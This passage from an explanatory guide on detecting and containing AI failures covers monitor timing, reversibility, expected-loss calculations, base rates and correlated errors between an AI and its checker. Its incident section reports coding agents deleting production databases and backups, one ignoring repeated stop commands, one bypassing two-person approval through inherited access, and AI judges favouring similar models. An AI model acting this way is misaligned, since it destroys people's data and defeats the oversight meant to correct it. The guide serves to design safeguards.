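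The same monitor can therefore be fast enough for one cause of failure and too slow for another, so a team should run the timing test separately for each cause. MarMot's sensitivity also leads to false alarms. On one track, the mirror-image version raised a false alarm in 53% of the runs in which a slightly faulty model stayed on the track. The rover's top speed was about 0.4 m/s, so the experiment shows how delay affects monitors but does not provide figures for a real car. In a second test, which used a simulated car, delay mattered less in most cases. The bad weather in that test was present from the start, so the monitors had longer to detect it.

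In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead from the signals passed between a driving system's components, such as detected obstacles and the planned path. In two simulated scenarios, it recognized 15.2 and 23.8 percentage points more of the moments in the three seconds before a collision than the best rival monitor with the same false-alarm target.

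A score of this kind does not show how early in those three seconds the first warning comes. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes as hard as the one in the example must start braking about one second before it would hit a stationary obstacle. A warning three seconds ahead would leave two seconds to start braking, while one 1.1 seconds ahead would leave only a tenth of a second. At 100 km/h, braking must start two seconds before impact, so a warning three seconds ahead would leave only one second. Cheng, Briand and Xie note that a three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene. They also set the monitor to misjudge about 5% of safe moments as dangerous, which would be far too many if each one triggered hard braking.

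Robotics researchers have started to include timing when they score failure detectors. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that carry out many different tasks, aims for the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time. *ReAP* (2026) measures when the first alarm comes as a share of the whole run and counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end. These scores help compare monitors, but they do not replace the timing test, because an alarm halfway through a run is too late if the robot has already dropped a glass.

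### Whether anyone can undo the harm

A failure that nobody can catch in time may still be tolerable if someone can reverse its effects. The team needs to know which effects are reversible, who can reverse them, and what that would cost. For example, a company that has paid €40,000 into the wrong account may get the money back, but it needs help from a bank and perhaps the recipient, and the real supplier remains unpaid in the meantime.

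A reversible action can often be undone only for a limited time. If an agent deletes a file and it goes to the recycle bin, the owner can restore it until someone empties the bin. The timing test then applies again, this time treating the moment someone empties the bin as the moment of harm. Anything that goes wrong while the file is missing counts as residual harm.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses reversibility, along with the stakes and the agent's capabilities, to decide how much failure detection an agent needs. It lists payments, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Actions taken through another company's software may be reversible or irreversible. These categories are rough, since a bank can sometimes stop or recall a payment.

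Partnership on AI concludes that irreversible actions call for stronger detection, but this is true only of detection that comes before the action takes effect. If an agent has permanently deleted the only copy of a database, the data cannot be recovered even if a perfect alarm sounds one second later. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it, and across several steps. For irreversible actions, the checks beforehand matter most.

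Correcting an AI system's error does not reverse an injury it has already caused. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission may not count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. For example, if a scan report misses a tumour, a hospital can correct the report in a minute, but the tumour may already have grown for months.

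### Incidents with AI agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the scarce evidence on how often people notice errors and manage to intervene. The study analyzed 695 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to 2026. It classed autonomy as low if the user took part in each step, and as high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected people or later actions. In another category, with 60 incidents, the failure was visible but people had no real opportunity to stop it. An incident could fall into several categories.

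| Problem | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| There was no time to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The biggest difference between low and high autonomy is how much time people have to intervene. When a person takes part in each step, there is usually time to check the output, but a wrong output may look right. The consulting firm Deloitte, for instance, delivered a report with invented references to an Australian government department, and an outside academic noticed them only after the report was published. An agent with high autonomy can finish a harmful action before anyone can check it. One coding agent deleted a company's production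 database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

Wang and colleagues warn that these counts describe reported incidents, not how often each problem occurs, and they draw no conclusions from differences between them. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The count of unnoticed errors is probably the least reliable, because an error that nobody ever notices cannot appear in a public database. Still, the pattern for the time to intervene is what one would expect when agents act without waiting for a person.

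Some of the cases show why response time needs to be measured separately from detection time. A director at Meta quickly noticed an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she had walked to her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

In other cases, the action itself removed the ability to undo it. The nine-second deletion also erased the backups that could have reversed it. Another agent, asked to clear one project's stored files, wiped an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A third removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking system and could not restore the person's place. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to ensure beforehand that actions can be undone, by limiting what the agent may do.

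### Holding an action to create time

When a failure does not pass the timing test, a team can try to speed up detection or the response. It can also delay the harm by holding the action before it takes effect. For example, if an agent can only mark a database for deletion, and the deletion happens a day later, people have a day to notice instead of nine seconds. Banks similarly delay suspicious payments.

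The hold has to be longer than the slowest detection and response combined. Suppose a clerk reviews the invoice agent's payments every four hours and needs up to half an hour to check and cancel one. A payment that enters the queue just after a review waits four hours for the next, so the hold must last more than four and a half hours. A two-hour hold would let many wrong payments through before the clerk saw them, and would also delay every correct payment by two hours.

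An automatic check can make the hold much shorter. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the consequences of each high-level driving command before the car carries it out, and rejects commands that would make the car unsafe or prevent it from completing its trip. In simulations where the researchers introduced faulty commands, the monitor improved the rate of completed trips. The results also depended on a good fallback, since a car that rejects a command still needs something else to do.

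Requiring a person's approval is another way to hold an action, but it works only if the agent cannot get around it. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It had inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company founder's database after he had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues point out that an instruction in a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others. A hold should therefore be enforced outside the agent's control, for example by the database's own permissions.

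Even a hold that the agent cannot bypass may fail if the reviewer approves everything without looking. It therefore makes sense to hold only actions with severe, hard-to-reverse effects, so that the reviewer has few enough to check properly.

Some AI systems cannot safely wait for a check on their output. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian keeps moving during the check, and may hit the pedestrian if it does nothing. Designers can still gain time by making the car drive more slowly, keep a greater distance or use sensors with a longer range. A hospital can hold a scan report until a second reader has checked it, but the wait may harm a patient with a suspected stroke.

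## Comparing what prevention and detection each save

A safeguard that passes the timing test may still save less than a measure that makes the failure rarer. To compare the two, a team can estimate the expected loss per decision, which is the average loss over a large number of decisions:

L = p[(1 − q)H + qR] + (1 − p)fC

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Failure rate, the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong |
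| q | Share of failures that a person or device catches and acts on |
| H | Full harm of a failure that takes effect |
| R | Residual harm of a failure that a person or device catches |
| f | False alarm rate, the share of correct decisions that set off an alarm |
| C | Cost of a false alarm |

The first term is the loss from failures, which is H for each one missed and R for each one caught. The second term is the loss from false alarms, which can occur only when a decision is correct. Unlike the ratings on an FMEA worksheet, these terms use real quantities, so multiplying them makes sense.

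Suppose a team lowers the failure rate by an amount Δp. The saving per decision is:

Δp × [(1 − q)H + qR − fC]

The last term is usually tiny. It is there because each prevented failure becomes a correct decision, which may set off a false alarm.

If the team instead raises the share of failures caught by Δq and the false alarm rate stays the same, it saves:

Δq × p × (H − R)

When R equals H, as when an alarm sounds only after a permanent deletion, this saving is zero no matter how many failures the detector catches. Such a detector adds to the loss, because people still have to deal with its false alarms.

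The two savings also depend on each other. Better detection makes the remaining failures less damaging, so preventing one saves less, and better prevention leaves fewer failures to detect. A team that calculates each saving separately and adds them will overestimate the total.

### A million payments

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent makes a million payments a year and gets one in a thousand wrong. A wrong payment costs £500 on average. The company can buy a detector that catches 80% of wrong payments but also flags 1% of correct ones. Clearing each false alarm costs £3 of a clerk's time. The company could also halve the number of wrong payments, for example by giving the agent better supplier records. All figures in the table are rounded.

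| Measure | Missed failures | Caught failures | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £500,000 | – | – | £500,000 |
| Detection, R = £50 | £100,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 | £170,000 |
| Detection, R = £450 | £100,000 | £360,000 | £30,000 | £490,000 |
| Half as many failures | £250,000 | – | – | £250,000 |
| Both, R = £50 | £50,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| Both, R = £450 | £50,000 | £180,000 | £30,000 | £260,000 |

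If the bank can usually stop a flagged payment, leaving only £50 of residual harm, detection saves £80,000 more than prevention. If the money has usually gone by the time anyone responds and the residual harm is £450, the same detector saves only about £10,000. The detector catches 800 of the 1,000 wrong payments in both cases, so its catch rate alone doesn't show the difference.

When the residual harm is £450, the company is better off halving the failures and not using the detector. With only 500 wrong payments left, catching 400 of them saves £20,000, which is less than the £30,000 cost of the false alarms.

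The same formula applies to reducing severity. If the company leaves the failure rate unchanged but halves the average harm, for example by capping each payment, the loss without detection also falls to £250,000.

### Why most alarms are false

The detector in this example catches 800 wrong payments and flags 9,990 correct ones, so only about 7% of its 10,790 alarms are real. Because correct payments outnumber wrong ones 999 to 1, wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more alarms than catching 80% of the wrong ones.

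Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is how common the failure is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives an example from computer security. A small network produces a million log records a day, and about 20 of them come from break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of the break-in records, the figure falls to 58%. The false alarm rate affects this figure far more than the catch rate does.

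The same is true of the payments. If the detector caught every wrong payment, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 7% to 9%. If it still caught 80% but flagged only one correct payment in a thousand, the share would rise to 44%.

A detector can therefore look much better in testing than in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor to detect when an AI agent gives up on a task or gets it wrong without producing an error message. At a setting that flagged 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failures, and 98% of its alarms were real. But the agent had failed in 87% of the test runs, far more often than anyone would accept in a real deployment. They calculate that only 25% of the alarms would be real if the agent failed in 5% of runs, and 6% if it failed in 1%. They recommend using the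 monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

A detector can be worth buying even if few of its alarms are real. In the payment case, there are about 12.5 false alarms for each failure caught, and clearing them costs £37 in total. If catching the failure saves £450, the saving outweighs that cost. It would not if each false alarm cost £50, for instance because a late payment led a supplier to stop a delivery.

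The calculation also assumes that the clerk keeps checking. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cites research on power stations, mills and ships which suggests that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

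Since q counts only failures that someone acts on, it falls when people stop trusting the alarms. If the clerk dismissed half of all alarms unread, q would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With a residual harm of £50, the yearly loss would roughly double, from £170,000 to £335,000, even though the detector would work as well as before.

### Running costs and diminishing returns

The comparison so far has assumed that the measures are free. In practice they cost money, so the company should choose the combination with the lowest total of expected loss, prevention costs and detection costs. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of using language models in IT and security work, draws on earlier research that likewise treats protection as spending with diminishing returns, to be balanced against expected loss.

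Prevention has diminishing returns. Without a detector, halving the 1,000 wrong payments saves £250,000, halving them again saves £125,000, and a third halving saves £62,500. If each halving costs £100,000, the company should stop after two. Real costs may well rise with each step, because developers tend to fix the easy causes first.

Suppose the detector costs £60,000 a year to run. If the residual harm is £50, the total with the detector is £230,000, compared with £325,000 for two halvings without it. Once the company has the detector, a wrong payment costs £140 on average, so one halving would save £70,000, which is less than it costs. If the residual harm is £450, the total with the detector is £550,000, which is more than the cost of doing nothing. In that case, the company should pay for the two halvings instead.

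Detection has diminishing returns mainly because catching more failures usually means flagging more doubtful cases. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would save £45,000 if the residual harm were £50. If raising it also tripled the false alarm rate to 3%, the extra false alarms would cost £60,000.

In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) measured this trade-off for AI reviewers that checked 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements. On one of four models, dividing the requirements among three agents raised the share of defects caught from 79% to 83%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 4.7% to 7.6% and more than doubled the text the model had to process. To compare the arrangements, Liu uses a formula like the one above that leaves out residual harm.

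For this model, dividing the work was worthwhile on the test memos if a missed defect was at least 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. In those memos, 37% of the items checked had defects. If only 1% had them, a miss would have to be 68 times as harmful as a false alarm. These ratios are rough. At a defect rate of 2%, Liu estimates a ratio of 34, but the data are consistent with anything from 10 to 134.

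Liu also had a single agent do the whole review three times. With a defect rate of 2%, flagging an item when at least two of the three reviews objected had the lowest expected cost as long as a miss cost less than roughly 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. Above that, flagging an item when any review objected was better. The team of three agents never had the lowest expected cost. A company therefore needs at least a rough idea of what misses and false alarms cost it before it can set a detector's threshold sensibly.

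Human review is often the largest running cost. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services and measured how much of the output people would have to check to leave at most 1% of items wrong. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had to check everything because they had no basis for skipping any item. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, reviewers needed to check only 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 setups.

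Ahuja then had the tool reread and correct its own output. This reduced the share to 44% but took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, and the errors stayed within the limit in only 16 setups. Most of the benefit had come from the first step, which was faster.

Some failures leave no trace in the material that a detector examines, so no amount of spending on detection will catch them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on American food benefits before the state pays them. An AI reviewer can notice that a caseworker mistyped the wages from a payslip, but it cannot notice income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. These errors come from caseworkers and applicants, but the same limit applies to AI failures.

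For errors that do leave a trace, the simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% and that staff correct 80% of those, so 64% are corrected. If, say, half of all errors left a trace, q could be at most 0.32. Under these assumptions, review that relies only on a statistical risk score for each case costs about seven times as much as review that adds the AI's flags. The simulation estimates the value of a good flagging tool, but Chohlas-Wood notes that the ability of such tools to find these errors is still largely unproven.

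### When the failure rate is unknown

Developers of a new AI system often have only a vague idea of its failure rate. They may still be able to decide by working out the rate at which their decision would change. The £60,000 detector pays for itself at any failure rate above about 1 in 4,000 if the residual harm is £50, and above about 1 in 440 if it is £450. If the company knows only that the rate is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000, it should buy the detector if the residual harm is £50, but not if it is £450.

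This does not help if the team cannot give even a range, or does not know what kinds of failure to expect. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that in such cases people should rely less on anticipation, which tries to stop harm before it occurs, and more on resilience, which is coping with harm and learning from it. Prevention is a form of anticipation. So is much of detection in use, because designers have to decide beforehand what a monitor should look for.

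Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipating a harm requires knowing what it will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. People often cannot know all this. Resilience requires general resources, such as knowledge, money and good communication, that people can apply to problems they did not foresee.

Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, concludes that resilience is usually better than anticipation. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Guarding against dangers that never come uses up resources that could have gone to real ones. Wildavsky also thought that a system becomes unable to adapt if its parts never face risk, so people have to "sample the unknown in small doses". A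 company that followed this advice might let its payment agent handle small sums early on, and keep money and staff free to repair the agent's mistakes.

The argument works only if each error is small enough to survive, someone notices it, and people learn from it before it spreads. AI can violate the last condition, because a flawed update to a widely used model would cause thousands of errors at once. Wildavsky's case for backup systems also requires that they not fail together with the parts they back up.

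Short objects that resilience often depends on earlier anticipation. Many hazards were discovered only because governments monitored public health, which they might not have done if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. Similarly, a company can learn from its agent's mistakes only if someone decided beforehand to record what the agent did.

Advocates of precaution reply that trial and error is the wrong method when a single error would be intolerable. Under a 2003 San Francisco law that Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote, the city may not postpone measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to people or nature merely because the science is not fully certain. For an AI system, this might mean preventing a catastrophic failure even though nobody has shown that it is likely.

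Wildavsky accepted a version of this. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) argues that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. The disagreement is mostly about how common such situations are.

People who favour precaution assume that they can recognize the intolerable outcome in advance and that avoiding it will not cause comparable harm elsewhere. Wildavsky and Wildavsky dispute the second assumption, objecting that the precautionary principle compares the danger of a technology with a regulation that supposedly does no harm to health. For example, a hospital that delays an AI scan reader until it is almost perfect avoids the reader's errors, but some patients may die of tumours that it would have found. This objection is strong when either choice could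 lead to deaths, but much weaker when the precaution has few drawbacks, as with a daily limit on how much money an agent can move.

### The value of keeping choices reversible

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) added an argument for caution that does not depend on any outcome being intolerable. They considered owners deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. If the owners preserve it now, they can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. Developing it therefore has an extra drawback, because the owners lose the chance to act on anything they later learn about the value of the wilderness.

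Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

Suppose a company is considering closing the department that handles payments by hand and giving the work to an AI agent. The department would be hard to reopen because its experienced staff would have left. The company gains £600,000 if the agent proves reliable and loses £400,000 if it doesn't. With even odds, closing the department now has an expected gain of £100,000, so the company would go ahead based on expected value alone.

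The company could instead run both for a year and close the department only if the agent proves reliable. The delay would reduce the gain from a reliable agent to £450,000, but an unreliable one would cost nothing. The expected gain is then £225,000, more than twice as much.

Waiting is valuable here only because the company learns from it. If the company waited a year without checking the agent's work and then closed the department anyway, the expected gain would fall to £25,000. Learning during the wait is therefore worth £200,000. The argument also assumes that the evidence will arrive in time and that gathering it won't cause the harm the company wants to avoid. A year of trouble-free payments may provide little evidence about a failure that happens once in a decade.

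Irreversibility can also count against a safety measure. The OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, may be irreversible. If a hospital spends its whole safety budget on a monitor built for one scan reader, it cannot move the money when a better model or a more serious problem appears. When the failure rate is uncertain, a safeguard that the hospital can rent, adjust or remove is therefore worth somewhat more than its expected saving.

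### Where the average misleads

The expected loss adds up everyone's losses as if one person bore them all. In the payment case, the company suffers most of the loss when money goes to the wrong account, but a false alarm may hurt a supplier by delaying a correct payment. A company that counts only the clerk's £3 as the cost of a false alarm will accept far too many of them.

The estimate of H can leave people out in the same way. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts the price of an error in a medical diagnosis at about $1,000. It multiplies the typical malpractice payout, roughly $500,000, by the small chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This may be a reasonable estimate of what an error costs a clinic in legal claims, but it leaves out the harm to any patient who does not sue. If a hospital used this figure to choose its safeguards, it would spend very little on preventing fatal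 errors.

False alarms may also fall mainly on a few people. Suppose half of the 9,990 false alarms affect a group of small foreign suppliers who receive 5% of the payments. About one in ten of their correct payments would then be held up, compared with one in 200 for everyone else, though the average would still be 1%. Short criticizes Wildavsky for a similar omission, because comparing total benefits with total harms reveals little about whether they are fairly divided. A team can at least calculate the loss for each group and ask whether those who bear most of it have agreed to it or gain anything from it.

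An average can also hide the few large failures that cause most of the loss. The average would still be £500 if 990 wrong payments were for £100 each and ten were for £40,100 each. A detector that caught 800 of the small ones and none of the large ones would have a catch rate of 80%. If it recovered nine tenths of each payment it caught, it would save £72,000 before the cost of false alarms. With the average of £500 and the residual harm of £50, the formula would give £360,000. When failures differ this much in size, the team should calculate the loss separately for small and large ones.

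Expected loss can also be the same for a steady cost and a rare disaster. An agent that loses £500 a thousand times a year has an expected yearly loss of £500,000. So does an agent with a 1% chance each year of losing £50 million in a single incident, for example because someone has tampered with the list of supplier accounts. A company with £20 million in reserves can absorb the £500,000 every year, but a £50 million loss would bankrupt it. In 99 years out of 100, the second agent would lose nothing and would look safe.

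A team can deal with this by first ruling out any option that makes an intolerable loss too likely, then choosing the remaining option with the lowest expected loss. MIL-STD-882E similarly never ranks an accident that could kill someone as a low risk. The company might set a hard limit of £4 million a day on the agent's payments. This would barely change the expected loss from ordinary mistakes, but a disaster would take at least five days to use up the company's £20 million reserves, so people would have that long to notice and stop it.

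## Testing whether a safeguard works as claimed

A calculation of expected loss is only as accurate as the failure rate, catch rate and false alarm rate used in it. The failure rate is usually the hardest to establish, because a good system fails so rarely that a test may not produce any failures.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose the invoice agent pays 3,000 test invoices without an error. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 correct payments is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower still. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. In general, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about:

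3 / n

The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would take over 420 million.

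A single death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the fatality rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even farther because deaths would be rarer.

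Fleets have driven much further since 2016. The robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and adds millions more each week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

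Neither account shows that the AI failed. But the human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include these two. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which is too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower. Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistical test.

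More common outcomes give an answer sooner. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, needed only about 50 million driverless miles to find 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports that the cars' rate of all police-reportable crashes in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', based on a small sample. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, but that is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

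Miles driven don't show whether a self-driving car is safe unless the number of failures is also known. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service in China, had driven over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but Understanding AI points out that the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Millions of uneventful miles provide little evidence about the chance of such an outage, because it can affect the whole fleet at once, so the miles driven by different cars are not independent tests of it. Software updates also change the system. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, which shows how the fleet has done so far but cannot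 rule out a new fault in the latest version.

### Planting known errors

A detector is much quicker to test, because testers can supply the failures themselves. If the agent gets 1,000 of the million payments it makes each year wrong, it takes almost four months to make 300 errors, and someone still has to find the ones the detector missed. Testers could plant 300 wrong payments in a copy of the system in an afternoon. If the detector catches them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. If it misses three, the best estimate is 1%, but the upper bound rises to 2.6%.

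Airports test people in a similar way. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

The test also needs correct payments, which are plentiful, because a detector that flags every payment would catch all 300 planted errors. If the detector raises no alarm on 3,000 correct payments, its false alarm rate is probably below 0.1%.

The main weakness of the method is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Suppose the testers create wrong account numbers by changing one digit. International account numbers contain check digits that expose any such change, so even a very crude detector would catch all 300. The agent's real mistake may be to pay a genuine account that belongs to a different supplier, and the check digits would then be correct. If 80% of real errors resemble the planted ones and the detector misses 1% of those,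 but it misses half of the rest, its true miss rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

That is more than ten times the bound from the test. In practice, miss rates differ widely between types of failure, as they did for the rover monitor MarMot.

Testers can reduce the problem by planting errors that the AI has actually made, and by asking people who did not build the detector to invent others. Past errors are still a biased sample, because the log contains only those that someone noticed. Reporting a separate bound for each type of error also makes sense, although it takes a larger test. Even if the detector catches all thirty planted errors of one type, the upper bound on its miss rate for that type is still about 10%.

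Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the detector catches 240 of 300 planted errors, or 80%, and flags 80 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 100 real errors, of which it missed 20. The true number is higher if real errors are harder to catch than planted ones.

Testing an AI agent may change the errors it makes. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model that complies under one form of oversight may not comply when its tools, incentives or monitoring change. A detector that catches every error in a test environment may therefore encounter different errors in use.

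### When the AI and its checker miss the same cases

Suppose an AI scan reader and a second AI that checks it each miss 1 tumour in 100. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about 1 tumour in 10,000. But if the checker misses 30% of the tumours that the first reader misses, they will both miss about 30 in 10,000.

| Out of 10,000 tumours | Independent misses | Checker misses 30% of the AI's misses |
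|---|---|---|
| Both miss the tumour | 1 | 30 |
| Only the AI misses it | 99 | 70 |
| Only the checker misses it | 99 | 70 |
| Neither misses it | 9,801 | 9,830 |

The checker misses 100 tumours in both columns, so it would score 99% on a test of ordinary scans either way. But the hospital needs the checker to catch the tumours that the first reader misses, and it catches 99% of those in one column and 70% in the other. A team should therefore test a checker on the AI's errors and use that catch rate to calculate expected loss.

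Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes both a system and its safeguard fail. The cause may be as simple as the failure of a shared power supply or a corrupted file that both programs read. If both are AI models, the cause may also be mislabelled scans that both were trained on.

Two checkers can miss the same cases even if they share nothing, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 2% of tumours are so faint that any reader misses 40% of them, and readers miss only 0.2% of the others. Each reader then misses about 1% of tumours overall. Two readers working separately will both miss 16% of the faint tumours, or 0.32% of all tumours. That is about thirty times the 0.01% expected if their misses were statistically independent.

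Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested a safeguard for ordinary software. Some engineers at the time hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification without cooperating, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

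Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. This was far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently, a hypothesis Knight and Leveson rejected at the 99% confidence level. Some programmers had made the same reasoning mistake, while in other cases different mistakes caused failures on the same unusual input.

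The programmers were students working on one small problem, so the size of the effect may be different in other software. A second version could still help, since most failures affected only one program. But the result showed that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a pair by multiplying the two failure rates without first measuring how often both programs fail together.

AI models may be even more alike than the students' programs, because many of them learn from much the same text and images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option test, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture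 had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both papers. Agreement on a wrong answer also measures something different from the 30% in the scan example, because it leaves out cases where only one model errs. A hospital or bank would still have to test its own pair of models. Until it has, it would be unwise to assume that a second model from another company provides an independent check.

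### Choosing a more independent check

The more a check differs from the AI in its inputs and method, the fewer causes can defeat both.

| Check | What it avoids sharing with the AI | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Another sensor, such as radar beside a camera | The camera's weaknesses, such as darkness and glare | An obstacle that neither sensor registers, or a shared computer that fails |
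| Another method, such as a test against the laws of physics | The AI's training data and learned errors | A wrong input that both rely on |
| A simple rule, such as a cap or a list of verified accounts | Almost everything except the data it looks up | A corrupted list, or an error that nobody foresaw |
| A person | The model's training and computer | Missing evidence, or seeing the AI's answer first |

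Another sensor helps most when it measures something the first cannot. In *Physical AI*, their survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The gripper's closed position does not confirm a secure grasp, but a camera or touch sensor could provide evidence about the cup itself. Similarly, the invoice agent's own report that it paid the right supplier is weak evidence, and confirmation from the supplier is much stronger.

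A safeguard that uses a different method from the AI can still depend on the AI's output. A monitor that compares a model's output across successive camera images will detect when a pedestrian disappears from one of them, but not when the model has missed the pedestrian from the start, because the output is then consistently wrong. Monitors that examine a model's internal activity depend on the model even more, because they cannot detect a feature of the image that never affects that activity.

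Simple rules are usually the most independent option, and testers can check them thoroughly, but each rule covers only some errors. A €10,000 cap always stops a wrong payment of €40,000 but doesn't stop one of €9,000. So a rule works best against the few errors that would do the most damage, with a broader but less reliable check for the rest.

People can know things that the AI never did, such as that a supplier phoned about a change of bank. Their judgment becomes less independent if they see the AI's answer before forming their own, as when radiologists follow wrong advice from a model. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words and that an AI agent's riskiest actions be verified through an independent channel. A hospital could have the second reader record a finding before seeing the AI's result, although this takes more time than reviewing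 the AI's report.

Choosing a checker also means weighing its independence against its quality. In the scan example, the checker that misses 30% of the AI's misses leaves 30 tumours in 10,000 undetected. A fully independent checker that misses 20% of all tumours would leave 20, so it would be the better safeguard despite scoring far worse on a general test, as long as its false alarms were not too burdensome.

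### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

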